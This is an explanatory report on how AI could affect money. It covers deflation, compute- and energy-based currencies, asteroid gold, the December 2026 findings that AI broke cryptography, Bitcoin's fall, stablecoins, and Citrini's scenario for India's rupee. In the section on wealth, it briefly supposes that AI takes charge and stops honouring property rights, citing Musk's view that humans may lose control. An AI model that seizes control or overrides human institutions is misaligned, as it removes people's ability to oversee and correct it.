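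If growth fell back to 2% the following year, the government could safely create only about $3,500 per person. Voters who had come to rely on $21,000 would object to the cut, and a government that gave in to them would cause high inflation. A central bank could also create too much money by accident, because official estimates of output arrive months late and often change afterwards. If it created enough money for 30% growth when the true figure was 10%, it would cause inflation of about 21%.

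A central bank also controls only the average level of prices. Suppose people spend half their money on things that robots can make and half on land, energy and other scarce things. If prices in the first half fall by 30% in a year, prices in the scarce half have to rise by 34% for average prices to rise by 2%. The central bank would have met its target, but a family that spent most of its income on rent would have become poorer.

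### Money based on computing or energy

People who give up on their own currency usually switch to another country's. Zimbabweans turned to the US dollar and the South African rand in 2009 after their own currency became worthless. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, but most people kept using dollars, and in 2025 the country made accepting Bitcoin voluntary. Most stablecoins, which are private digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, are tied to the dollar, so they spread its use.

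Some technologists nevertheless expect money to be tied to whatever AI needs most. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called computing power the currency of the future. He also suggested giving everyone a share of an advanced model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. Anyone who sold their share would presumably want money for it, so the idea resembles a new kind of welfare payment more than a new currency.

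A token that bought a fixed amount of AI work would be a bad way to save. If the price of AI work falls by three quarters each year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate, a token worth $100 today will be worth $25 in a year and less than $2 in three years. A token that represented a fixed share of the world's computing power would avoid this, but its value would rise and fall with the AI industry, like a share in a chipmaker, so shops that set prices in it would have to change them constantly.

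Musk has called energy the true currency, since no government can create it by passing a law. Henry Ford had proposed replacing gold with "energy currency" in 1921, and in the 1930s the American Technocracy movement wanted to divide the nation's yearly energy supply equally among its people, using certificates. These would expire if unused, and only the person who received them could spend them. Like Marx's vouchers, they would have prevented anyone from building up a fortune.

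Energy is easier to define than computing power, because a kilowatt-hour will run the same heater in ten years. But electricity is expensive to store, and its value depends on where and when it is available. German wholesale prices were below zero for more than 450 hours in 2024, mostly when there was too much sun or wind. People sometimes call Bitcoin energy money because computers use a lot of electricity to produce it, but nobody has to give a Bitcoin owner electricity in return. Scott Alexander doubts that superintelligences would settle for currencies designed by humans when they could invent better ones.

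### Would asteroids make gold worthless?

Gold is valuable partly because it is hard to produce more of it. People have mined about 216,000 tonnes, and mining adds less than 2% to that total each year. Aschenbrenner expects asteroid mining to end this scarcity.

Aluminium is one precedent for such a collapse. It cost about as much as silver in 1884, when builders used it to cap the Washington Monument. Two years later, inventors found a cheap way to extract it with electricity, and within a generation it was an ordinary industrial metal.

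Gold in space is harder to get. Iron meteorites, which probably resemble the metal in some asteroids, typically contain around a gram of gold per tonne, no more than the ore in many mines on Earth. To double the world's gold, miners would have to process a solid metal asteroid about four kilometres across. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission took seven years and about $1 billion to bring back 122 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023. Robots and cheaper rockets could change these figures greatly, but the same robots would probably reopen unprofitable mines on Earth first.

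Aschenbrenner's order of events is also odd because it requires investors to accept his view of bonds but ignore his view of gold. If investors fleeing from bonds expected gold to lose 90% of its value by 2033, they would have little reason to buy it in 2028. The price would fall as soon as enough people believed the forecast, long before anyone landed on an asteroid.

A collapse in gold prices would hurt people and central banks that own gold, but it wouldn't bring down major currencies. The US stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, and no major currency depends on gold today.

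### Would wealth lose its power?

Musk's fortune consists mostly of shares. According to Zhu, when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Musk about getting so rich just as money was losing its importance, Musk answered that his fortune only represented a percentage of the companies he had founded. His shares could give him power over factories, rockets and AI even if nobody used dollars.

Before *The Intelligence Curse*, Rudolf Laine argued, writing as L Rudolf L, that capital would matter more after AGI than before it. By capital he means factories, data centres and software, as well as the money to buy them. Money is currently bad at buying talent. Rich people often can't tell who is talented, talented people are scarce, and the best of them may care more about their own projects than about pay. The Wright brothers, who funded their aeroplane from a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley to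 powered flight, though he had $50,000 from the US War Department.

AGI would remove these obstacles. Anyone who could pay for the chips could run a thousand copies of the best engineer, and none of them would leave to start a rival company. Money would buy results more easily than ever, while people without money would lose their main way of earning it. If everyone also had equally good AI investment advisers, everyone's savings would grow at about the same rate. Someone with $1 million would stay about 100 times as rich as someone with $10,000, however rich both became.

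Laine expects prices to survive as long as many separate parties trade with one another. The exception is a single AI that plans the whole economy, which some of Laine's critics consider quite likely. A superintelligence that controlled everything would have no need to honour old bank balances or share certificates. A small group that controlled the superintelligence might reward loyalty instead of wealth. People who say that money won't matter after AGI therefore often mean that saving up for that world is a bad plan because savings may not survive the transition, which is a more modest claim than Musk's.

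They also argue that savings, even if they survived, would be worth less to their owners. Someone who already owned half a planet would gain little from the other half. The strength of this argument depends on c, the number in the interest rate formula that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If c is 1, doubling your wealth does you as much good when you are rich as when you are poor, so savings are still worth having. If c is 2, a doubling is worth only a hundredth as much once you are 100 times richer. People who want money for influence, or to live longer than others can afford to, might never feel they had enough.

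Scott Alexander doubts that AI companies or governments would let a superintelligence rule by its own moral judgement, because each would rather it obeyed them. He thinks democratic governments are more likely to tax the fortunes away. Voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of economic growth might be less willing to tolerate immortal ones whose work nobody needed. The investor Vinod Khosla is less confident. Lichtenberg reports that he agreed with Musk's prediction about 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla has also warned that a small elite could thrive while everyone else struggled.

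The disagreement is mostly about who would enforce property rights. A share is a legal claim, and it is worth something only while courts can make companies obey. If states stay in charge, Laine's argument is strong, and taxes would determine how unequal people became. If AI takes charge, property lasts only as long as the AI respects it. Musk appears to expect the second outcome. He told The Economist that humans were unlikely to stay in control, and that controlling companies "won't really matter" once AI is in charge. On this view, the rich would lose their power along with everyone else, which is a much darker prediction than free food and housing.

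### What could happen before superintelligence?

Falling prices would take the least time. If output grew by 30% a year and central banks did nothing, prices would fall by about 10% in five months, the time between AGI and superintelligence in *AI 2027*, and by about 45% in 27 months. Central banks would almost certainly respond, so an average fall this large is unlikely. But software, legal advice and other work done on computers could become very cheap within months of AGI, because supplying more of it requires no new factories.

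Physical goods would take longer. Manufacturers shipped roughly 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. To reach one robot per person by 2036, that number would have to double every six or seven months. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson estimates machines would just after AGI, it would reach about 13 million in ten years, or one for every 600 people. Musk's date therefore depends on a superintelligence arriving well before 2036 and making robots multiply much faster. Andersson considers the date the weakest part of the prediction, partly because laws and politics move more slowly than technology and robots won't spread evenly across the world.

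Planning a whole economy without prices would also require abilities far beyond those of human experts, as would mining asteroids on a large scale. But a currency could lose people's trust before AGI if a government printed money for a boom that never came. Wealth could also lose its power early. A government needs only laws and police to confiscate a fortune, and it might act as soon as voters believed the owners of AI were about to become too powerful to tax.

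## Could AI break the systems that payments rely on?

Every payment except cash depends on computers that send each other messages. AI could find mathematical weaknesses in the cryptography that protects these messages, or flaws in the software that handles them. AI agents that buy things on people's behalf might also move payments away from banks and cards.

### What protects a payment

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The sender signs with a secret number called a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signatures are safe only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time. To prevent this, most systems use either RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on different mathematical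 problems.

A banking app checks a signature to make sure it has reached the real bank, then encrypts what it sends. A chip card uses a secret key to produce a new code for each purchase. Bitcoin has no bank to check with, so anyone who can sign for a coin can spend it.

| What fails | What a criminal could do | What might limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Read passwords, card details and payment orders | One-time codes, spending limits, fraud checks |
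| Digital signatures | Pose as a bank, forge payment orders, spend other people's cryptocurrency | Banks can reverse payments, but Bitcoin has no such remedy |
| Software | Bypass the cryptography, change records, shut systems down | Backups, independent records, manual checks |

The largest thefts so far have bypassed the cryptography. In 2016 hackers got into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used the bank's credentials to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Other banks stopped most of the orders, but $81 million disappeared in the Philippines. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by tampering with the software its staff used to approve transfers, so that the staff gave the hackers' transfers genuine signatures.

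### The December 2026 findings

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software patch cannot remove them. The companies told the US government but did not publicly name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

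They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST, the US standards agency. Those newer algorithms use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers, which could in theory break both RSA and elliptic curves. Both companies had expected the switch to these algorithms to take several more years, but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027.

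On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. It warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to read later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Such collection matters less for payments than for state secrets, because a card number stolen today will expire within a few years. The NSA and two other agencies also said the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

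Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it affected algorithms now in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said people should not worry about their bank accounts.

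The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery and told people to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

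Both could be right, because a discovery can make an attack far easier without making it practical. Breaking RSA-2048 with publicly known methods would take very roughly 2^112 steps. A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need more than 160 million years. A discovery that cut the work to 2^90 steps would make the attack four million times faster, but it would still take about 39 years. Another improvement of the same size would cut that to five minutes.

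Someone else could make the next improvement. Other people could find the same weaknesses during 2027 if open-weight models lag in mathematics by four to seven months, as they do in hacking. Knowing that the weaknesses exist would help them. Davidson thinks OpenAI's published graph helped its rivals build reasoning models in the same way. The NCSC has not changed its timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to switch their highest-priority systems. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption. But signatures have generally been slower to change, and forged signatures are the greater danger to payments.

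The new algorithms may have weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack by Claude Mythos Preview that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards themselves. This attack is unrelated to the December findings.

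Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the best measure of readiness is how easily an organisation can swap one algorithm for another. Such swaps are hard for banks because their cards, cash machines and security hardware stay in use for years.

### Bitcoin's fall

By 4 December Bitcoin had lost 15% in 48 hours (BNN Bloomberg, *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000*, 2026). It reached a low of about $40,900 the next day (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*, 2026) and was back above $48,000 on 7 December (International Business Times, *Bitcoin Plunged as AI Threat Sparked Crypto Sell-Off*, 2026).

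Bitcoin's low was about half its price on 4 November and about a third below its high on 1 December, so roughly half of the fall came before the NSA's warning. A false rumour that OpenAI had proved ordinary computers could match quantum ones also unsettled investors, and Bitcoin kept falling after OpenAI denied it. Still, fear about cryptography probably explains much of the drop after the warning, because cryptocurrencies that advertise protection against quantum computers rose at the same time, with Zcash gaining about 30% in a day.

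The report about RSA-2048 is weak evidence about Bitcoin's security, because Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an attack on those curves. Cameron Winklevoss, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini, pointed out that Bitcoin doesn't use P-256, the curve people were worried about. That is only partly reassuring, since neither the companies nor the agencies have named a curve, and some weaknesses could affect both P-256 and Bitcoin's curve.

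### How each kind of money could recover

Estonia has already dealt with something like a broken signature scheme. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 760,000 of its identity cards, which people used to sign documents and log in to their banks. The flaw could let an attacker calculate a card's private key from its public one. Estonia suspended the affected certificates and issued new ones, mostly over the internet, and people kept their legal identities throughout.

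A central bank could do much the same. It keeps its own record of how much money each commercial bank has. If criminals forged payment orders, it could stop the payment system, check the banks' identities by other means, issue new keys and reverse the false payments. Courts could order people to return stolen money, and cash would still work.

Stopping payments, however, would soon leave companies struggling to pay wages and suppliers. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, moves more than $4 trillion on an average day. If the forgeries went unnoticed for weeks, innocent people would have received and spent some of the money, so reversing the payments would cause new losses.

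No authority can stop or reverse Bitcoin payments, and a thief's signature would look exactly like the owner's. Developers would have to agree on new rules and persuade the people who run the network to adopt them. Bitcoin's last upgrade took three years, according to Geoff Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered. He halved his forecast for Bitcoin's price in 2027 after the NSA's warning.

Owners would then have to move their coins to new keys. Bitcoin handles about seven transactions a second, or 600,000 a day. If 50 million addresses each needed one transaction, the move would take almost three months, even if the network processed no other payments. Post-quantum signatures are also larger. Under one of NIST's standards, a signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with about 70 for Bitcoin's current ones, so each batch of transactions would hold fewer payments unless the network raised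 its limits.

By common estimates, at least a quarter of all bitcoins are at addresses whose public keys are visible, which would make them the easiest to steal. Some owners have died or lost their keys, so they can't move their coins. The network's participants would have to either freeze the abandoned coins or let thieves take them, and freezing them would break Bitcoin's promise that nobody can take away an owner's money.

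An emergency might speed up changes to Bitcoin's rules. In 2016, a hacker took some $50 million from an investment fund on Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network. About a month later, most Ethereum users adopted new rules that returned the money. A minority refused, and the network split into two currencies. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, reports that Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, expects Bitcoin's developers to act with more urgency than usual. But changing the rules after a theft would be much harder if nobody could prove which transactions were thefts.

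### Flaws in banks' software

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, including the bank JPMorgan Chase, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the danger. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, described the model as a serious new cyber risk, and finance ministers discussed it at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings.

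By August more than 100 companies were warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Banks can also use AI to find flaws before criminals do, but fixing the flaws in time is difficult. A bank tests each patch before installing it, because a bad one can stop payments. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, some of them in banks. Meanwhile, attackers can use AI to work out from a patch how to attack systems that haven't installed it, as the open-weight model GLM 5.3 did with Firefox. This leaves banks less time for testing.

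Banks buy software and computing services from many of the same suppliers, so one flaw could disable several banks at once. Customers who couldn't reach their money for a few days might withdraw it once access returned, which could turn a technical failure into a bank run.

### Would AI agents pay with stablecoins?

In a scenario by Citrini Research, AI agents abandon payment cards for stablecoins to save their owners the fees. On small purchases, the saving can be large relative to the price. An American online shop might pay 30 cents plus 2.9% to accept a card, so if an agent bought a piece of data for one cent, the seller's fee would be about 30 times the price. On some networks a stablecoin transfer costs less than a cent, arrives in seconds and works across borders at any hour. An agent can also control a stablecoin wallet without its own bank account.

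Cards have advantages that matter more when AI agents do the shopping. If an agent orders 100 chairs instead of ten, or a fraudster tricks it, the cardholder can dispute the charge, whereas a stablecoin payment is usually final. Sellers could also avoid a separate fee on each tiny purchase by charging the card once a month for the total, as cloud computing companies already do. Visa and Mastercard both announced card payments for AI agents in April 2025.

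Payments can be cheap and instant without stablecoins. India's UPI, which transfers money directly between bank accounts, was handling about 20 billion payments a month by August 2025. The case for stablecoins is stronger for cross-border payments, because bank transfers between countries are often slow and expensive.

Figures for stablecoin use differ enormously because most transfers don't pay for anything:

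| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stablecoins in existence, end of 2025 | about $300 billion |
| Stablecoin trading, 2024 (IMF) | $23 trillion |
| Payments for goods, services, wages and the like, 2025 (McKinsey and Artemis) | about $390 billion |
| Payments with Visa cards, year to September 2025 | about $14 trillion |

People mostly used stablecoins to trade other cryptocurrencies. Stablecoin payments came to less than 3% of Visa's, and AI agents made a tiny part of them. Agents could quickly increase these payments, since software can switch payment methods much faster than people change their habits, but sellers would have to accept stablecoins too.

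### Runs on stablecoins

The International Monetary Fund warned in December 2025 that stablecoins could suffer runs. An issuer takes a dollar for each token and invests it, mostly in short-term US government debt. If holders doubt they will get their dollars back, they rush to sell. The issuer then has to sell its investments quickly, which could disturb the market for that debt. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell to about 87 cents after its issuer, Circle, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves was in the failing Silicon Valley Bank. USDC recovered when the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

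The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to keep their reserves in cash and other safe short-term assets, such as government debt due within 93 days. This would protect them from most of the bond losses that Aschenbrenner predicts. If interest rates jumped from 2% to 10% overnight, debt due in three months would lose only about 2% of its value. Even that could exceed an issuer's own capital, though, and a run would force the issuer to sell at a loss.

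Most stablecoins run on networks that use the same kinds of signatures as other cryptocurrencies, so they would be in danger too if those signatures were broken. They would be easier to rescue than Bitcoin, because the dollars behind them are in banks and government debt, and the largest issuers can freeze stolen tokens and issue replacements. The issuer would still have to work out who owned what before the thefts began.

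### A stronger dollar and weaker small currencies

About 97% of stablecoins are tied to the dollar. Bessent argues that their growth will strengthen the dollar's position and increase demand for US government debt. The size of the effect depends on where the money comes from. An American who moves $1,000 from a money market fund into a stablecoin adds little demand for government debt, because the fund probably held it already. A Nigerian who sells naira to buy the same stablecoin creates new demand for dollars.

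That sale also weakens the naira. Suppose people in a small country have the equivalent of $50 billion in local bank deposits, and its central bank has $10 billion in foreign reserves. If they move a tenth of their deposits into dollar stablecoins, the central bank has to sell half its reserves to keep the exchange rate steady, or let the currency fall. Local banks lose deposits and can lend less. The central bank's interest rate also has less effect, since it doesn't apply to savings in dollars.

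The IMF calls this currency substitution and considers it especially dangerous for countries with high inflation or weak institutions. One of its studies estimated that stablecoin flows in 2024 equaled 7.7% of annual output in Latin America and the Caribbean, a larger share than in any other region.

People in countries with unstable currencies bought dollars long before stablecoins existed, but paper dollars are hard to buy in large amounts and can't be spent online. Anyone with a phone can get stablecoins in minutes, although governments can forbid local exchanges and shops to handle them. An AI agent managing a family's savings might move the money into stablecoins at the first sign of inflation. If millions of agents did this on the same day, a slow loss of confidence in the currency could become sudden.

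## Would exporters lose their trade and their currencies collapse?

A currency can also fall because foreigners stop buying what a country sells. India is the usual example. It pays for much of what it imports by writing software and doing office work for foreign companies, and AI might do both more cheaply. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, made this idea famous with *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, an essay published on 22 February 2026. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028, and Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

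### Citrini's scenario

In the scenario, AI coding tools become so good by 2026 that companies can build software they used to rent. Those that don't build it still demand discounts by threatening to. Software companies respond by laying off staff and spending part of the savings on AI. ServiceNow, which charges for each employee who uses its software, loses 15% of its licences at clients that cut 15% of their workers.

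In 2027 AI agents begin to shop on people's behalf. They compare every seller, renegotiate subscriptions and avoid card fees by paying in stablecoins. Delivery apps, insurers and estate agents lose the profits they made from customers who were too busy to shop around.

Office workers who lose their jobs take worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce now drives for Uber and makes $45,000, and competition from people like her pushes down drivers' pay. People who still have good jobs save more in case they lose them. Shops and other consumer businesses therefore sell less, so they replace more of their staff with AI.

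Falling sales usually make companies invest less, which would slow the process down. But Citrini expects spending on AI to keep growing because it replaces wages. A company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. It has quadrupled its AI budget and still cut its costs by $15 million.

Citrini calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that national accounts include but that "never circulates through the real economy". In its scenario, a cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 people in Manhattan, but that work generates no wages to spend in shops.

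In this scenario, the US is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Software companies default on their loans, life insurers that financed those loans get into trouble, and markets crash in November. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak of October 2026. Workers' share of output has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. House prices are falling in San Francisco, Seattle and Austin, and investors have begun to doubt whether people with excellent credit will repay their mortgages. Government bonds gain early in the crisis as the ten-year yield falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner predicts.

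In one scenario, Taiwan and South Korea prosper because they make AI chips, while India suffers most. Its IT companies sell the work of programmers who cost a fraction of what American programmers do, but an AI agent costs little more than the electricity it uses. Clients of Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and Wipro cancel contracts throughout 2027. The rupee loses 18% against the dollar in four months, and by early 2028 the International Monetary Fund has begun "preliminary discussions" with the Indian government.

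### How investors reacted

The S&P 500 fell 1% on the Monday after Citrini published the essay. DoorDash and American Express, which both do badly in the scenario, fell by more than 6.5%, according to The Edge Singapore. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was perhaps the first time fiction had helped cause a market dip.

Investors had other worries that day. IBM's shares fell 13% after Anthropic said Claude could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. *Stock Market Update*, a daily market report, links sharp falls in the shares of the investment firms KKR and Blackstone partly to news that a competitor, Blue Owl, was limiting withdrawals.

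An index of Indian IT shares fell by as much as 5.3% on the Tuesday, its worst drop since August 2023. ThePrint's *Indian IT stock selloff deepens on AI scare after Citrini report* (2026) reports that this brought its loss for February to about 21%, or more than $54 billion. The index must have been down about 17% before that day, so most of the fall reflected fears investors already had.

In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Noah Smith doubts that the Citrini post told professional investors anything new. He thinks traders panicked and sold the companies it named. DoorDash is his best evidence, because its software was easy to copy long before AI. Its profits come from having many restaurants, drivers and customers on one app, and a coding agent can't produce those.

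### Can an economy produce too much?

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from a large trading firm, uses a rule of national accounting to argue against the idea of ghost GDP. All output is also counted as spending by consumers, companies, governments or foreigners. If output rises, at least one of these groups must be spending more, so output can't keep growing while demand collapses.

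Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 40%, so they consume 70, and investment and government spending make up the other 30. AI then moves 20 from workers to owners. Consumption falls to 60. If companies invest an extra 10, or the government spends it, output stays at 100. If nobody does, companies can't sell everything they make, so they produce less.

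The accounting rule therefore excludes a ghost economy but not a recession, because spending and output also match when both are falling. In Citrini's scenario the American economy shrinks in 2027, which is consistent with the rule. But Citrini has to explain why nobody else spends enough to make up the shortfall.

Citadel Securities thinks a lasting slump would require much faster adoption of AI, the replacement of nearly all workers, unlimited computing power, little new investment and no help from the government. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, also sees little sense in the idea that too much productivity would cause a crash. Smith complains that Citrini's essay gives no explicit model of the economy, which makes its assumptions hard to find. He can think of two ways an AI boom might cause a crash but considers neither likely. Daly reports in *The Convergence Problem* that the economist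 Paul Krugman compared the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, and that Mike Konczal built a formal model of its argument about who gets the gains.

Citrini also says little about the gains from lower prices. In its scenario, the commission for a home buyer's agent drops from at least 2.5% to under 1%. On a $500,000 house, that saves at least $7,500, which the buyer or seller can spend on something else. Companies that replace $100 of labour with $10 of AI would have to cut their prices if their competitors made the same switch.

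Governments could also send people money. Citrini argues that politicians would take too long to agree, but in 2020 the US Congress approved payments to most Americans within weeks of the first lockdowns. Citrini also argues that interest rate cuts can't make human intelligence scarce again. That is true, but payments restore people's spending whatever the reason they lost their income. Such payments would be harder for a country that had to borrow in dollars, which makes the Indian part of the scenario more worrying than the American part.

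Limited computing power might slow the whole process. If more companies want AI, computing power becomes more expensive, and some workers become cheaper than the AI that could replace them. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Citadel strategist Frank Flight (2026) argues that the computing power a task needs grows with the square of its complexity, which may prevent AI from replacing workers in general. But if the cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, AI that costs twice as much as a worker today will cost half as much as the worker in a year. Chip shortages would have to be severe to offset that for long.

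Citrini's best historical support is the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Allen thinks another such pause began in the US and Britain in the early 1970s. Both cases show that workers can miss out on growth for decades. But output kept growing, so they are poor evidence that demand would collapse.

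In Citrini's scenario, the best AI agents of 2028 are "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", which is close to superintelligence. AI like that would presumably also speed up AI research, weapons development and much else. The scenario mostly covers the bad mortgages it causes, and leaves out most of the effects that other forecasters expect.

### What supports the rupee

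Indian importers need dollars, and they get them from exporters, from Indians who work abroad, and from foreigners who invest in India or lend to it. The rupee falls if they want more dollars than these sources provide at the current exchange rate, unless the central bank sells some of its own. IANS's *India's CAD dips to 2 per cent of GDP in July-September quarter* (2026) gives the central bank's latest figures:

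| July to September 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Goods, exports minus imports | −88.6 |
| Services, exports minus imports | +53.9 |
| Investment and similar income | −21.7 |
| Money sent home by Indians abroad | +39.3 |
| Other transfers (the remainder) | −2.1 |
| **Current account** | **−19.2** |
| Deposits from Indians living abroad | +122.8 |
| Foreign direct investment | +6.1 |
| Foreign purchases of shares and bonds | +0.3 |
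| Companies' borrowing abroad | +7.5 |
| Other capital flows (the remainder) | −42.6 |
| **Increase in reserves** | **+74.9** |

Services pay for about three-fifths of India's goods deficit. In most years India has a current account deficit, not the surplus that Citrini reports. Because it already depends on money from foreigners, it is more vulnerable to a loss of exports than Citrini assumed.

The enormous deposits came from a temporary scheme in which the Reserve Bank of India offered banks cheap terms for swapping foreign currency deposits into rupees. *India's CAD At $19.2 Bn In Sept Quarter On Primary Income Outflows* (Syed, 2026) attributes the record rise in reserves to this scheme. A year earlier, such deposits had brought in only $2.5 billion. India will have to repay this money, as IMA India's *Living with a weaker rupee* points out about the recent inflows in general, so the reserves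 give India time without making it richer.

### Losing 30% of India's IT exports

Citrini puts India's IT exports at over $200 billion a year, and *Has AI broken the Indian IT model*, from Zerodha's Daily Brief, puts them at more than $250 billion. Losing 30% of them would cost India between $60 billion and $75 billion a year. India's annual output is about $3.8 trillion if a deficit of $19.2 billion is 2% of one quarter's output, so the loss would be 1.6% to 2% of that.

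The brokerage Emkay expects India's current account deficit to be 1.3% of output in 2026–27, according to BasisPoint Insight's *India 2026-27 CAD Seen at 1.3% of GDP* (2026). The lost exports would raise it to around 3%, which would be uncomfortable but below the 4.8% of 2012–13. The increase could be smaller, because people who lost their jobs would buy fewer imports, or larger, if Indian companies started paying American ones for AI.

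India could adjust in several ways:

- **Spend reserves.** India had nearly $700 billion at the end of 2025, enough to cover a loss of this size for about ten years if nothing else changed.
- **Let the rupee fall.** Imports would become dearer for Indians, and Indian goods would become cheaper for foreigners.
- **Raise interest rates.** This would attract foreign money and reduce spending on imports, at the cost of slower growth.
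- **Restrict imports.** Gold is the likeliest target, because Indians buy a great deal of it as savings.

How far the rupee would have to fall depends on how much trade responds. In 2025–26 India imported $775 billion of goods and exported $441 billion, according to The India Forum's *India's External Sector Woes*. Suppose that each 10% fall in the rupee cuts spending on imports, in dollars, by 3% and raises export earnings by 3%. Each such fall would then improve the trade balance by about $36 billion a year, and closing the gap would take a fall of 16% to 21%. If trade responded twice as strongly, a fall of 8% to 10% would be enough. Citrini's 18% is therefore a reasonable size for the fall.

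The rupee could also fall within the scenario's four months. Exports would decline more slowly because IT contracts often last several years, but currency traders would sell rupees as soon as they expected the cancellations. In 2013 the rupee lost about a fifth of its value between May and late August, after the Federal Reserve hinted that it would buy fewer bonds. India recovered without help from the IMF, partly by offering banks a similar swap scheme for deposits, and repaid those deposits in 2016 with little trouble.

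The IMF's involvement is the least convincing part of the story. India turned to the IMF in 1991, when its reserves would have paid for about three weeks of imports. Reserves of nearly $700 billion would pay for almost 11 months of goods imports. They could still run down quickly if foreign investors left or the new deposits came due while exports were falling.

India's IT industry employs nearly six million people, only about 1% of the workforce, so its decline would hurt the country's balance of payments much more than total employment. It would still be a disaster for cities such as Bengaluru, where IT salaries support builders, drivers and restaurants.

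### What moved the rupee in 2026

The rupee had already weakened past 90 to the dollar before Citrini's essay appeared. RSM's *Market Minute Indian rupee depreciation* reports that people blamed failed trade talks with the US and an effective American tariff of about 35%. The currency had also been losing 3.7% a year since 2014, so some further decline in 2026 needs no special explanation.

Then the US and Iran went to war, and the Strait of Hormuz closed. The price India pays for crude oil rose from $70 a barrel to more than $140 in March, then fell to $78 after the two countries signed a memorandum, according to EY's *Indian Economic Pulse* (2026). India imports roughly 1.8 billion barrels a year, so a $40 increase lasting a year would cost it about as much as losing 30% of its IT exports. India's actual bill grew less than these prices imply because it couldn't get as much oil. Its March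 imports were 41% lower by volume than a year earlier.

In June the chief economist of an Indian bank expected the rupee to steady because cheaper oil, foreign money and the central bank's measures were relieving the pressure on it (Sen Gupta 2026, *Rupee Nears Another Goldilocks Phase as External Risks Recede*). That pattern fits an oil shock much better than a loss of software exports, which cheaper oil wouldn't reverse.

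AI has probably had a smaller effect on the rupee through the stock market. Between April and September, foreigners sold $9.3 billion more in Indian shares and bonds than they bought. IntelliNews' *India's depreciating currency a symptom of structural problems for New Delhi* attributes the selling of shares partly to taxes and partly to India's shortage of listed chip and AI companies. On this account, the rupee suffered because investors wanted to own AI companies elsewhere, even though Indian exporters hadn't yet lost business to AI.

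The economist Srinivas Raghavendra (2026) goes much further in *India's Economic Problems aren't About Currency or Gold*. He argues that the falling rupee shows that traders expect India to depend on foreign AI and its other businesses to struggle to compete with those that use it. He points out that the rupee began to fall before the war. But the American tariffs also began before the war, and he offers no test that would separate traders' views of AI from the other causes.

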